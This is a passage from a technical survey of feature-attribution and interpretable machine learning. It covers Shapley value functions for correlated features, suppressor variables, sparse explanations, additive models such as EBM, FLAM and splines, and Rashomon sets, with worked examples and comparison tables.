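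If no single baseline is natural, the explainer can average over many baselines from the data, which amounts to interventional replacement. The explainer must still choose whether to take the missing values together from one real case, which preserves the correlations among them, or separately from different cases. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that outputs x₁·x₂, where half the cases are (0, 0) and the other half are (1, 1). The average output is 0.5 if the two values come from the same case and 0.25 if they come from different ones. By completeness, the attributions at (1, 1) then sum to 0.5 or 0.75, respectively.

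### The dispute over correlated features

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement in 2017. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they used interventional ones as an approximation, which is exact if the features are independent. Other researchers then developed approximations that account for correlations. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, objected that this was a step backwards because SHAP should have been defined with interventional averages in the first place.

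Their argument distinguishes an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. In the real world, income and debt may have a common cause. Inside the program, the entered numbers cause the output, and changing the entered income leaves the entered debt unchanged. To measure the effect of the income entry, an explainer should therefore set it and let the other entries vary as they do across all applicants. If the explainer instead considers only people with that income, the typical debt changes too, and the effect of debt gets mixed with the effect of income. This argument doesn't require knowing how income and debt influence each other in the real world.

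Sundararajan and Najmi also criticize conditional replacement, but they argue from axioms. Their Dummy axiom requires an attribution of zero for any feature that the model doesn't use. Conditional replacement violates this axiom by giving the copied feature a nonzero attribution. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a sensitive feature. In a 2020 test on data from 442 diabetes patients, they fitted a linear model that ignored seven of the ten features, and conditional replacement still gave those seven nonzero attributions.

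Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, under some technical conditions, Shapley values with a fixed baseline are the only attributions that satisfy Dummy and four other axioms. Three of these require attributions to add up when models are added together, treat interchangeable features equally and not depend on units of measurement. Under the fourth, if a feature can only raise the output, increasing it must not lower its attribution. If this fourth axiom is replaced with proportionality, the only method that qualifies is Integrated Gradients. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. So even people who reject conditional replacement can't use axioms to choose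 a method until they agree on which axioms matter.

Some objections to conditional replacement are weaker than they look. Sundararajan and Najmi also say that conditional values don't add up across models, but this happens in their example only because they leave out unused features. The case to be explained is x = 5 and y = 5, which is very rare. In all other cases, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2. For the model y², with y as the only feature, y gets an attribution of 22.5. For the model x, with x as the only feature, y gets nothing. But for y² + x, y gets 13.25. If both features are included every time, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25. The axiom that fails is again Dummy, since y gets 2 from the model x, which doesn't use y.

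Estimating the averages from data raises another objection. If no other applicant in the data has exactly the same income, age or debt, knowing any one of these features identifies the applicant. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. Treating similar values as equal avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions changed with how similar the values had to be, and they saw no clear way to choose this threshold.

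Interventional values have also drawn criticism. If a model adds two independent features that have the same value but different averages, interventional and conditional replacement both give them different attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that it makes sense, because the feature further from its average does more to move the output away from its average. This seems right if the purpose is to explain why a case is unusual.

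The main argument for conditional values is that a feature can matter without being an input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the indirect influence debate. On one view, a feature has influence if the model could get the same information from other features, as when a lender removes race from the inputs but keeps the zip code.

The drawback is that the explanation then depends on which unused features the analyst lists. In 2020, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, but not to the model, it received credit and the other features received less. In the copied-feature example, leaving x₂ off the list raises the attribution to x₁ from 0.5 to 1, although the model and the case are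 the same. As an alternative for their gene data, Chen and colleagues trained a model with a penalty that spreads weight over correlated genes, so interventional values spread the credit too.

Experiments have not settled the dispute, partly because each side can choose the standard for comparison. In 2019, Janzing and colleagues trained linear models on smartphone sensor data and compared both kinds of Shapley value with each feature's weight times its difference from the average. The interventional values were closer. But Chen and colleagues' formula shows that this product is the interventional Shapley value for a linear model, so the result gives little reason to prefer either kind.

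In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) simulated the model 2x₁ + x₃, with an unused feature x₂ that had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. A feature's importance was the average amount by which knowing it reduced the squared error in guessing the model's output. With interventional replacement, x₁ had an importance of 4 and x₂ had 0. With conditional replacement, x₁ had 2.72 and x₂ had 1.28, almost a third of the same total. Gnasso writes that the choice between the two methods "is not a settled matter" and treats their results as measurements of different quantities.

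This is the most convincing position, and it fits Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the choice should depend on the purpose of the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends that anyone publishing Shapley values name the value function. Otherwise, a reader who sees an attribution of zero can't tell whether the model ignores the feature or the feature carries no information.

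### Inputs that never occur in the data

Janzing and colleagues' argument assumes that the model's output is meaningful for any combination of entries. But interventional replacement combines one applicant's age with another's income, debt or job, and the result may be impossible. Hooker and Mentch's *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019) gives the example of pregnant men, and Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues' *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The training data contain no such cases, so training never checks the model's output for them.

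In the copied-feature example, the functions x₁ and 101x₁ − 100x₂ return the same output whenever x₁ equals x₂, so they agree on every case in the data. At (1, 1), the interventional Shapley values are (1, 0) for the first function and (101, −100) for the second. The conditional values are (0.5, 0.5) for both, because they depend only on cases that occur. The interventional values correctly show that the second function's output would change sharply if the two features ever differed, for example because of a faulty sensor. But −100 would badly mislead someone who only wants to know why a real applicant got a certain score.

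Hooker and Mentch studied how correlated features affect permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. In their 2019 simulations, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. With random forests and neural networks, these two had higher importance than three other features with the same weight, and often higher importance than a feature with a larger weight. With linear models, the features were ranked correctly.

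They traced the problem to the regions without data. In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on x₁ and not on the correlated feature x₂. The forest approximated this well where there were data, but its output also varied with x₂ in the empty corners where one feature was high and the other low. Each tree still has to make a prediction there, and it bases this on whichever distant cases fall in the same leaf. Linear models avoid the problem in these simulations because their inductive bias matches the true relationship, which is linear, so they extrapolate correctly into the empty regions.

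Borgonovo and colleagues confirm that the problem affects SHAP as well as permutation importance. One of their remedies converts every feature to a bell-curve scale, then shuffles only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. They prove that the resulting cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that their dependence has the same form as in a multivariate normal distribution. In their experiments, the restricted measures were much better at identifying the important features.

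The remedy assumes a particular form of dependence instead of assuming independence, and this assumption can also be wrong. When Gnasso used a Gaussian copula for two features with a different kind of dependence, the 95 percent confidence intervals for their importance contained the true value only 80 and 88 percent of the time. Even with the right form, coverage fell to 73 and 68 percent at a correlation of 0.9, and collecting more data didn't help. Gnasso recommends reporting a single importance for a group of correlated features.

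*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that keeps interventional replacement but considers only inputs close to the data. If x₁ is an exact copy of x₂, though, x₁ must be 1 whenever x₂ is 1, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) again. No method can both stay within the data and show which of two identical features the model uses, because the model's output on the data is the same whichever one it uses.

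Queries outside the data also create a security problem. Studies cited in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* show that a model's owner can exploit them to make the model's explanations look harmless.

### Suppressor variables

Correlated features can mislead readers even when there is no explainer and the model is completely transparent. Suppose that y = z is the quantity to predict, that d is a disturbance independent of z, and that the features are

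x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d

The best model, y = x₁ − x₂, predicts y exactly. It gives x₂ a weight of −1, although x₂ by itself carries no information about y. Subtracting x₂ removes the disturbance from x₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model has to adjust for age, which it does by giving age a negative weight. A doctor would be wrong to read that weight as a sign that older people are at lower risk. Additive models have the same problem, because a curve for age can represent this kind of adjustment.

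Most explainers also give the suppressor a nonzero value. For example, let z be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let d be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. When z = 1 and d = 2, the features are (3, 2) and the output is 1.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 1 | −1 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.82 | 0.18 |
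| Causal Shapley value, if x₂ affects x₁ | 2 | −1 |
| Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |

The conditional value of x₂ is positive, although its weight and its interventional value are negative. Knowing only that x₂ is 2 gives no information about z, so the expected output stays at 0. Knowing only that x₁ is 3 raises the expected output to about 0.64, because part of the 3 may come from the disturbance. Knowing x₂ as well removes this uncertainty and raises the output to 1. The conditional value of x₂ is half of the increase from 0.64 to 1.

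*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in a simulation that many explainers, including SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, rated suppressors as important. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) explained why in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, by deriving formulas for a two-feature problem. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both kinds of SHAP value give the suppressor a nonzero attribution whenever the disturbances in the two features are correlated. Counterfactual explanations also change the suppressor. In the example above, the closest input with an output of 0 is (2.5, 2.5), which lowers x₁ and raises x₂, so if x₂ were a patient's age, the explanation would suggest increasing it.

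Wilming and colleagues also note that a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature, which might make it look twice as important. But the weights depend on the features' units, and in their two-feature problem the suppressor always has the smaller weight once both features are scaled to the same spread. They also expect real suppressors, unlike theirs, to have some relation to the outcome. According to the 2021 paper, the extent of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

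The covariances in the last row come from the activation pattern, a method Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014. It measures how each feature varies with the model's output across the data. The suppressor gets zero because the output is z, which is independent of d. Later versions extend the method to additive models and to local explanations of nonlinear models. Haufe and colleagues argue that common uses of explanations, such as scientific discovery or checking a model against expert knowledge, require a method that gives nonzero values only to features statistically related to the outcome.

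The weight of −1 is still faithful to the model. If a clerk enters an age that is too high, the predicted risk falls, and an explanation that assigned zero to age would hide this. Haufe and colleagues themselves say that most attribution methods aim only to identify the features a model uses. The activation pattern, by contrast, can be unfaithful to the model. In the copied-feature example, it gives x₂ the same value as x₁, although the model ignores x₂. So neither number can simply be read as a feature's importance. The weight shows how the output changes when one entry changes, and the activation pattern shows which features vary with the output in the data.

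Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to use a feature. If a real change raises the disturbance d by 1, both x₁ and x₂ rise by 1 and the output stays the same, because the model uses x₂ to cancel the effect of d on x₁. This matters when an auditor finds a nonzero weight on a protected attribute in a hiring model. The model may be using the attribute to predict job performance, or it may be removing the attribute's influence from another feature, such as a test score that is lower for one group at the same level of ability. The auditor can't tell which from the weight alone, and also needs data on how the attribute relates to test scores and to performance.

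## Sparsity and smoothness: what equally accurate models leave out

People can't take in an explanation that lists hundreds of features, so many explanations show only a few, and some models use only a few of those available. Both are called sparse, but a sparse explanation may describe a model that uses many features. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas measure a model's interpretability by how few features it uses, how few interactions it has, and how few of its effects change direction.

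A sparse explanation can describe a sparse model exactly, but it has to omit part of a model that uses many features. For example, if the features are independent and each has a variance of 1, the output of the model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ has a variance of 10. The best explanation with three features adds up those three, which gives it a variance of 3, or 30 percent of the output's variance. A more flexible explanation using the same three features wouldn't capture more, because they carry no information about the other seven.

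The loss depends on how evenly the model spreads its weights. If three features had a weight of 3 and the other seven a weight of 1, the best three-feature explanation would capture 27/34 of the variance, or 79 percent.

### Choosing which features to show

LIME chooses its features with the lasso, a regression that adds a penalty of λ·Σ|wᵢ| to the squared error. A large enough λ sets every weight to zero. As λ falls, features get nonzero weights one after another, and LIME stops when it has the requested number of features. It then refits their weights without the lasso penalty.

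If the features are independent, they enter in order of the size of their weights. In the ten-feature model they would all enter at the same λ, so random differences in LIME's sample determine which three it shows. There are 120 possible sets of three. Two independent runs pick the same set less than 1 percent of the time, and 29 percent of the time their lists have no feature in common. Each list is accurate about the features it contains. The lists vary because LIME is limited to three features and nothing in the model favors one set over another.

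Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, replace the lasso with a hard limit. They turn each feature into conditions that take the value 1 or −1, and look for weights w that

minimize the average of ¼·(w·z − f(z))² over inputs z near x, subject to w·x = f(x) and at most k nonzero weights

In their example, a lender sets an applicant's interest rate at 8 percent. With k = 2, the explanation attributes −3 points to the applicant's low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history, which add up to 8. The requirement that w·x = f(x) is KernelSHAP's local accuracy property. But KernelSHAP can't limit the number of features, because it generally gives every feature a value, and if only the largest values are shown, they no longer add up to the prediction.

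Requiring an explanation to be sparse and also to match the model's output exactly can increase its error on other inputs. Suppose all ten features in the earlier model equal 1, so the output is 10. The unconstrained three-feature explanation returns 3. To return 10, the explainer has to spread the missing 7 across those three features, which raises each weight from 1 to 3.33. If all combinations of 1 and −1 are equally likely, the average squared error rises from 7 to 23.3, while an explanation that always returned 0 would have an error of only 10. The increase is smaller in a narrow neighbourhood, where a constant term can supply most of the missing amount.

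Koriche and colleagues accept this drawback because they care more about the relevance error, the average of ¼·(f(z) − f(x))² over the inputs z to which the explanation gives the same value as the case x. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the share of those inputs that get the opposite decision. If an approved applicant is told that income above $65,000 and a debt ratio below 30 percent were decisive, a relevance error of 0.02 means the lender would refuse 2 percent of applicants who match on both.

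Computing the best explanation by this standard is extremely hard for neural networks. A program has to search through the possible sets of features and, for each one, average over exponentially many inputs. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimize the error in the formula above, which they call the fidelity error, and prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ · fidelity error

Here σ controls how closely the sampled inputs cluster around the case. Each feature keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so a share of at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k) of the inputs match the case on all k features shown. On matching inputs the explanation returns f(x), so the two errors are equal there. With five features and σ = 1, the relevance error is at most 4.8 times the fidelity error. In the experiments it was never more than twice as large.

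They give two algorithms. The first solves the problem exactly for a given sample. For 100 features and k = 5, its guarantee requires about 2.9 million samples to keep the sampling error below 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. The second repeatedly takes a gradient step and then keeps the best k weights that still reproduce the prediction. Its worst-case guarantee allows a fidelity error about 500 times the optimum when k = 5 and σ = 1, but in practice its average error on each dataset was at most 6 percent above the exact solver's. The exact solver proved its answers optimal on all datasets with up to 69 binary features. On larger ones it usually reached its two-minute limit, while the second algorithm took about a tenth of a second.

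The tests covered neural networks on 16 datasets, with ten cases each and five weights per explanation. LIME never reproduced the model's prediction exactly. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap between the two ranged from 0.03 to 0.78 across datasets. LIME's fidelity error was often lower than the exact solver's, which is possible because LIME doesn't have to match the prediction. But its relevance error was higher than the solver's on 15 datasets and equal on one, with a median ratio of 1.3 between LIME's error and the solver's.

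Koriche and colleagues attribute this difference to the exact match, but the match can't be the direct cause. Adding a constant to LIME's explanation would make it reproduce the prediction, but the same inputs would still get the same value as the case, so the relevance error wouldn't change. Requiring an exact match must help by changing which features the explainer picks or their relative weights.

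The results also show that five-weight explanations can be far less reliable on one dataset than on another. On a credit approval dataset, 0.7 percent of the inputs that matched the exact solver's explanation got the opposite decision. On Nomao, a dataset with 149 binary features, 22.5 percent did.

### How additive models fit their curves

Unlike a limit on an explanation, a training algorithm's preference for few features changes the model itself, and test accuracy may not reveal what the model is missing. This was a main concern of Chang and colleagues, who compared additive models in a 2021 conference paper. They studied nine algorithms, four of which show the main differences.

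| Algorithm | How it fits a curve | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Spline | Joins cubic pieces and penalizes curvature | Smooth curves |
| Fused lasso (FLAM) | Gives each observed value its own level and penalizes differences between neighbouring levels | Flat stretches with few jumps |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) | Adds small one-feature trees, taking the features in turn | Stepped curves on many features |
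| Best-first EBM (EBM-BF) | Adds each small tree on the feature that reduces the error most | Stepped curves on few features |

A spline is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) explains that modern software chooses the weights by maximizing a penalized likelihood, which is higher for a better fit and lower for a rougher curve. A common measure of roughness is the sum of squared second differences, (θₖ₊₂ − 2θₖ₊₁ + θₖ)², over neighbouring points of the curve. The fused lasso penalizes the absolute first differences, |θₖ₊₁ − θₖ|.

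Suppose the true risk rises by 1. If it rises in a single jump, the spline penalty is 1² + 1² = 2. If it rises in ten equal steps, the penalty is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, a hundred times less. A spline therefore turns jumps into slopes unless the data strongly support a jump. The fused lasso penalty is 1 in both cases, so a jump adds no extra penalty. But a dip of depth 1 has a penalty of 2, 1 for the fall and 1 for the rise, however few cases it covers. The fused lasso therefore tends to flatten dips that affect only a few people.

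Both versions of EBM build each curve by boosting, in which every new tree fits the error left by the earlier trees. EBM fits a tree on every feature in each round, so even a weak feature can repeatedly account for part of the remaining error. EBM-BF fits each new tree on only the strongest feature at that point, so it may never use a weak feature if stronger, correlated features can supply most of the same information.

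### The same accuracy with different curves

Chang and colleagues trained the algorithms on ten classification datasets. The table compares their AUC with that of logistic regression and a random forest. AUC is the probability, given here in percent, that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset | EBM | EBM-BF | FLAM | Spline | Logistic regression | Random forest |
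|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| Breast cancer | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Churn | 84.4 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 84.3 | 82.1 |
| COMPAS | 74.3 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
| Credit (fraud) | 98.0 | 97.3 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Heart disease | 85.5 | 83.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 86.9 | 85.4 |
| MIMIC-II (intensive care) | 83.4 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 82.8 | 79.3 | 86.0 |
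| MIMIC-III (intensive care) | 81.2 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 78.5 | 80.7 |
| Pneumonia | 85.3 | 84.7 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 83.7 | 84.5 |
| Support2 (hospital deaths) | 81.3 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 80.3 | 82.4 |
| Average | 86.6 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 85.3 | 85.5 |

The averages of the four additive algorithms are within 0.4 points of each other. On COMPAS they differ by at most 0.3 points, while a single algorithm's results vary by about 1.5 points between runs. EBM-BF was the one of the contradictory COMPAS models described earlier that showed no racial difference in risk. It has the highest AUC of the four, so someone who chose by accuracy would not see the racial difference that EBM, FLAM and the spline all show. For length of stay, FLAM's curve is flat, while the spline's climbs steeply.

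To measure how many features a model depends on, Chang and colleagues remove all its curves and restore them one at a time, always choosing the curve that reduces the error most. They plot the remaining error against the number of curves restored. The area under this plot is near 0 if a few features account for most of the reduction in error and near 50 if all features contribute equally, as in the ten-feature model. The average area was 20.4 for EBM and 16.2 for EBM-BF. Even the less sparse EBM models therefore got most of their accuracy from a few features, and the two algorithms differ mainly in how they treat the minor ones.

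Features that matter little overall can still matter for small groups. Chang and colleagues compared the models' cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. On COMPAS, EBM-BF's loss was 0.5 percent higher than EBM's overall but 6.5 percent higher for Asian defendants. When they removed race from EBM, its loss rose by 0.1 percent overall and by 6.1 percent for Asian defendants. They conclude that sparse models can be unfair to minorities.

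The COMPAS figures are weak evidence for this, because the dataset contains only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants among 6,172 people. For the Asian group, the loss rose from 0.470 with EBM to 0.500 with EBM-BF, a total increase of 0.93 across the 31 people. A single person could account for almost all of that increase, if EBM gave that person's actual outcome a probability of 50 percent and EBM-BF gave it 20 percent. For the Native American group, by contrast, EBM-BF had a lower loss than EBM, and removing sex from EBM also lowered the loss, by 5.3 percent.

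Adult, a census dataset with 32,561 people, provides better evidence. EBM-BF's loss was 7.4 percent higher than EBM's for the 10,771 women and 4.8 percent higher for men. It was 19 percent higher for the 271 people in the race category "Other", but the gap was nearly the same for Black people (5.4 percent) and white people (5.2 percent). EBM-BF's loss was also 5.3 percent higher overall, so the two models were not really equally accurate, despite AUCs of 92.8 and 93.0. The cleanest comparison keeps the algorithm fixed and removes one feature. When sex was removed, EBM's loss rose by 5.8 percent for women and 1.5 percent for men.

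### Jumps in the intensive-care data

Smoothness, like sparsity, can hide patterns. Chang and colleagues examined models that predict deaths among 24,508 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-II. One feature measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors often skip this measurement for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average, 332. As a result, a group of low-risk patients has exactly this value.

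EBM and FLAM show a sharp drop in risk at 332. The spline can't bend that quickly, so its curve is distorted between about 300 and 600, and it underestimates the risk of patients in that range. The drop comes from how missing measurements were recorded, not from how lungs work. A model that reproduces it wrongly gives a low risk to a patient whose measured value is 332, but a doctor who sees the drop can at least find the mistake and add a separate feature for missing measurements. The spline's curve looks medically plausible, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

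For systolic blood pressure, the tree-based curves dip near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, which lowers the risk for patients just past them. The spline and FLAM miss the dips. FLAM's miss is consistent with its fused lasso penalty, since few patients have such high blood pressure, whereas many share the value 332.

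The explanation for the dips is plausible, but a later test in the same study casts some doubt on it.

### Recovering known curves

Nobody knows the true curves in real data, so Chang and colleagues also created datasets whose true curves they knew. They kept the real features of six datasets and replaced the outcomes with ones generated by a trained model. They did this with five types of model, which gave 30 datasets. The five were EBM, FLAM, a spline, logistic regression and XGB, a boosted-tree algorithm that, like EBM-BF, chooses the best feature at each step.

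Each algorithm recovered the curves best when the same kind of model had generated the data. For blood pressure, the spline did well on data generated by a spline and badly on data generated by FLAM, and the reverse held for FLAM. When a spline generated the data, the true blood pressure curve was smooth, but EBM and XGB still produced curves with an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175.

Those are two of the three places where the trees had found dips in the real data. No doctor's decision could have caused the dips in the generated data, so the method or the distribution of the patients must have. The dips at 175 and 225 in the real data may still reflect treatment, but the tree-based curves alone don't establish this. It would help to check the treatment records of patients on either side of each threshold.

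Chang and colleagues then scored each algorithm by its worst result across the five generators, since the user of a real dataset doesn't know which kind of curve it contains. They scaled the distance from the true curves so that the best algorithm on each generated dataset got 100 and the worst got 0. The last column of the table is the sum of each algorithm's ranks on six properties, and lower is better.

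| Algorithm | Feature density | Worst-case fidelity | Sum of six ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAM | 17.2 | 53.8 | 17 |
| XGB | 18.8 | 52.2 | 13 |
| EBM | 20.4 | 38.1 | 12.5 |
| Spline | 19.3 | 35.1 | 22 |
| EBM-BF | 16.2 | 22.8 | – |
| Logistic regression | 19.4 | 20.3 | 25.5 |

They recommend tree-based models, with EBM narrowly first. But FLAM has the best worst-case fidelity, which is the most direct test of whether a curve can be trusted, and EBM is well behind it. EBM's average is slightly better than the spline's, mainly because the spline did very poorly on the pneumonia data. The spline beat EBM on four of the six datasets. A separate test on real data estimated each algorithm's statistical bias, and XGB and FLAM again did better than both EBM and the spline.

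EBM's first place depends on how the ranking, where fewer points are better, treats sparsity. The ranking counts using many features as an advantage, and EBM ranks first on this property. Without it, XGB would lead with 9 points to EBM's 11.5. If the ranking favored using few features instead, XGB would have 11 points, FLAM 13 and EBM 16.5. Chang and colleagues judged another of the six properties, the ability to detect anomalies, from the intensive-care cases, where they took the jumps to be real.

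The ranking is a reasonable guide for someone searching records for hidden disparities or data errors, because they want to see many features and sharp jumps. It gives less support to the general claim that tree-based models are the most trustworthy. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) cites the study for the narrower and better-supported claim that tree-based models balance sparsity, fidelity and accuracy better than splines. Splines also had the largest gap between their accuracy and fidelity ranks, so a high AUC is a particularly poor reason to trust a spline's curves.

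Chang and colleagues say they left out the small datasets common in research on splines, where assuming smoothness can make up for a lack of data. Their smallest dataset, on heart disease, had 457 patients. Plain logistic regression had the highest AUC on it, and the spline had a higher AUC than any tree-based model, but these differences were much smaller than the variation between runs.

### What later comparisons found

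*Sparse Additive Model Pruning for Order-Based Causal Structure Learning* (2026) proves that a step function can come as close as desired to any continuous curve, but adds that choosing the number of flat pieces is difficult. Step functions are therefore not inherently less expressive than smooth ones, and the two differ mainly in what they assume when data are limited. In an early comparison on 20 regression datasets, *GAMI-Net* (2020) found that additive neural networks and EBM predicted about equally well. It suggested that the networks would do better if the true curves were smooth and EBM if they were stepped, which agrees with the test on generated data.

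Larger studies have since confirmed that additive models predict well, but they haven't identified a single best one. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven additive models with five black-box models on 20 datasets and found the additive models competitive in accuracy. Among the additive models, EBM and one built from neural networks offered the best combinations of accuracy and interpretability.

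Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula, consistently did best at predicting quantities. No stable ranking emerged for predicting categories, and a dataset's characteristics didn't help to predict which method would do best. All ten of Chang and colleagues' datasets involve predicting categories, so a ranking based on them may not hold on another dataset.

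Billa and colleagues also found that methods that explicitly optimize for sparsity took significantly longer to train. Sparsity can reduce accuracy too. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026), a limit of 50 features sped up training and left fewer curves to inspect, but in one comparison it was too low for good accuracy. With much higher limits, the same approach was more accurate than EBM with pairwise interactions.

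Newer algorithms let the user choose how smooth the curves should be. *ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) boosts cubic polynomials instead of flat steps, and its curves can range from discontinuous to smooth up to the second derivative. Smoothness matters in fields such as transport economics, where analysts need to know how demand responds to a small change in price, which a stepped curve can't show. On real datasets, the version without constraints predicted better than existing additive models, and imposing smoothness or other constraints reduced accuracy modestly. *BAM* (2026) restricts each curve further, to a compact formula, on the grounds that free-form curves can be hard to interpret.

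Smooth curves may also have an advantage where training data are missing. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built a spline model with pairwise interactions. On a benchmark of 300 datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. They then cut connected regions out of the training data, tested the model inside those regions, and compared it with LightGBM, a boosted-tree model that isn't additive.

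The share of variance explained fell less for the spline model than for LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets, and the average difference across all 22 was 0.25. But two datasets account for more than half of the total advantage, and the median is 0.12. The spline model is also both smoother and closer to additive than LightGBM, so the comparison can't show which assumption helped. For most datasets, Dimitriadis and colleagues chose the missing regions by searching for places where a nearest-neighbour model failed. These regions may have been especially hard for LightGBM, because its trees also predict from local averages.

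A smooth curve can still be wrong where there are few or no data. Chang and colleagues warned in 2021 that splines extrapolate too confidently where there are few cases, and gave the steep curve for length of stay on COMPAS as an example. Some of Dimitriadis and colleagues' own curves bend sharply in regions that contain no data, but they print a histogram of the training cases behind each curve so that readers can see which parts are based on data. *Inherently Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Models for Online Learning in Cyber-Security Problems* (Kolicic, Caron and colleagues, 2024) uses additive Gaussian processes and draws a band around each curve that widens where data are scarce. The width of the band depends on an assumed length scale, which sets how quickly the curve can change, so trusting the band still means relying on an assumption about smoothness.

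## Correlated features and equally accurate models

Chang and colleagues' additive models reached nearly the same accuracy on COMPAS but differed in how race affected their predictions. Such differences are especially likely when features are correlated, because a model can get the same information from either of two features. An explanation may describe one of these models perfectly and still mislead readers about what the data support.

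### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this ambiguity the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set is the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines it for a class of models F, a loss L that measures prediction error, and a margin ε. If f* is the best model in the class, the set contains every f in F with

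L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) · L(f*)

Correlation between features makes this set wider. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus random noise, the features and the noise each have a variance of 1, and a linear model learns the two weights. The best weights are (1, 1), with a squared error of 1. If one weight rises by δ and the other falls by δ, the error increases by 2(1 − ρ)δ², where ρ is the correlation between the features. The table shows how far the weights can move in this way if ε is 5 percent.

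| Correlation | Largest δ | Range of each weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 to 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 1.50 |
| 0.99 | 1.58 | −0.58 to 2.58 |

If two features have a correlation of 0.9, one lender's model might be 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and another's 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂. If both lenders published their weights, each would be explaining its own model exactly, but the two explanations would rank the features in opposite orders. At a correlation of 0.99, a feature that raises the outcome can get a negative weight.

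This problem differs from unfaithfulness. If an explainer reported equal weights for the first lender's model, a better explainer would correct the error. No explainer can remove the disagreement between the two lenders, because their models differ. A faithful explanation is enough for an applicant who wants to know why the first lender refused a loan, but a researcher who wants to know which feature matters in the world also has to ask whether another equally accurate model would rely on a different feature.

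### How learning algorithms choose between correlated features

When the data barely distinguish two features, the learning algorithm's inductive bias largely determines which one the model uses. The lasso, which adds a penalty λ on the absolute values of the weights, tends to drop one of them. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and their covariances with the outcome in one sample are 1.00 and 0.97. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.67 and 0.37. With λ = 1 they are 0.41 and 0.11, and with λ = 1.6 they are 0.20 and 0. A new sample could easily reverse the small difference in covariance, and the lasso would then keep the other feature.

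*The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, assumes that the lasso always keeps exactly one feature from a correlated group. This assumption is too strong, because the lasso gives two correlated features the same weight at every λ if their covariances with the target are equal. Caraker and colleagues did not test it.

In gradient boosting, a first tree that splits on x₁ removes much of the signal that x₁ and x₂ share. Later trees fit only the remaining error, so they are less likely to split on x₂. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) compared a single large boosted model with a collection of independently trained models that had the same total number of trees. The large model had the least reproducible SHAP values of any method tested, which makes sense because its extra trees only continue the same sequence.

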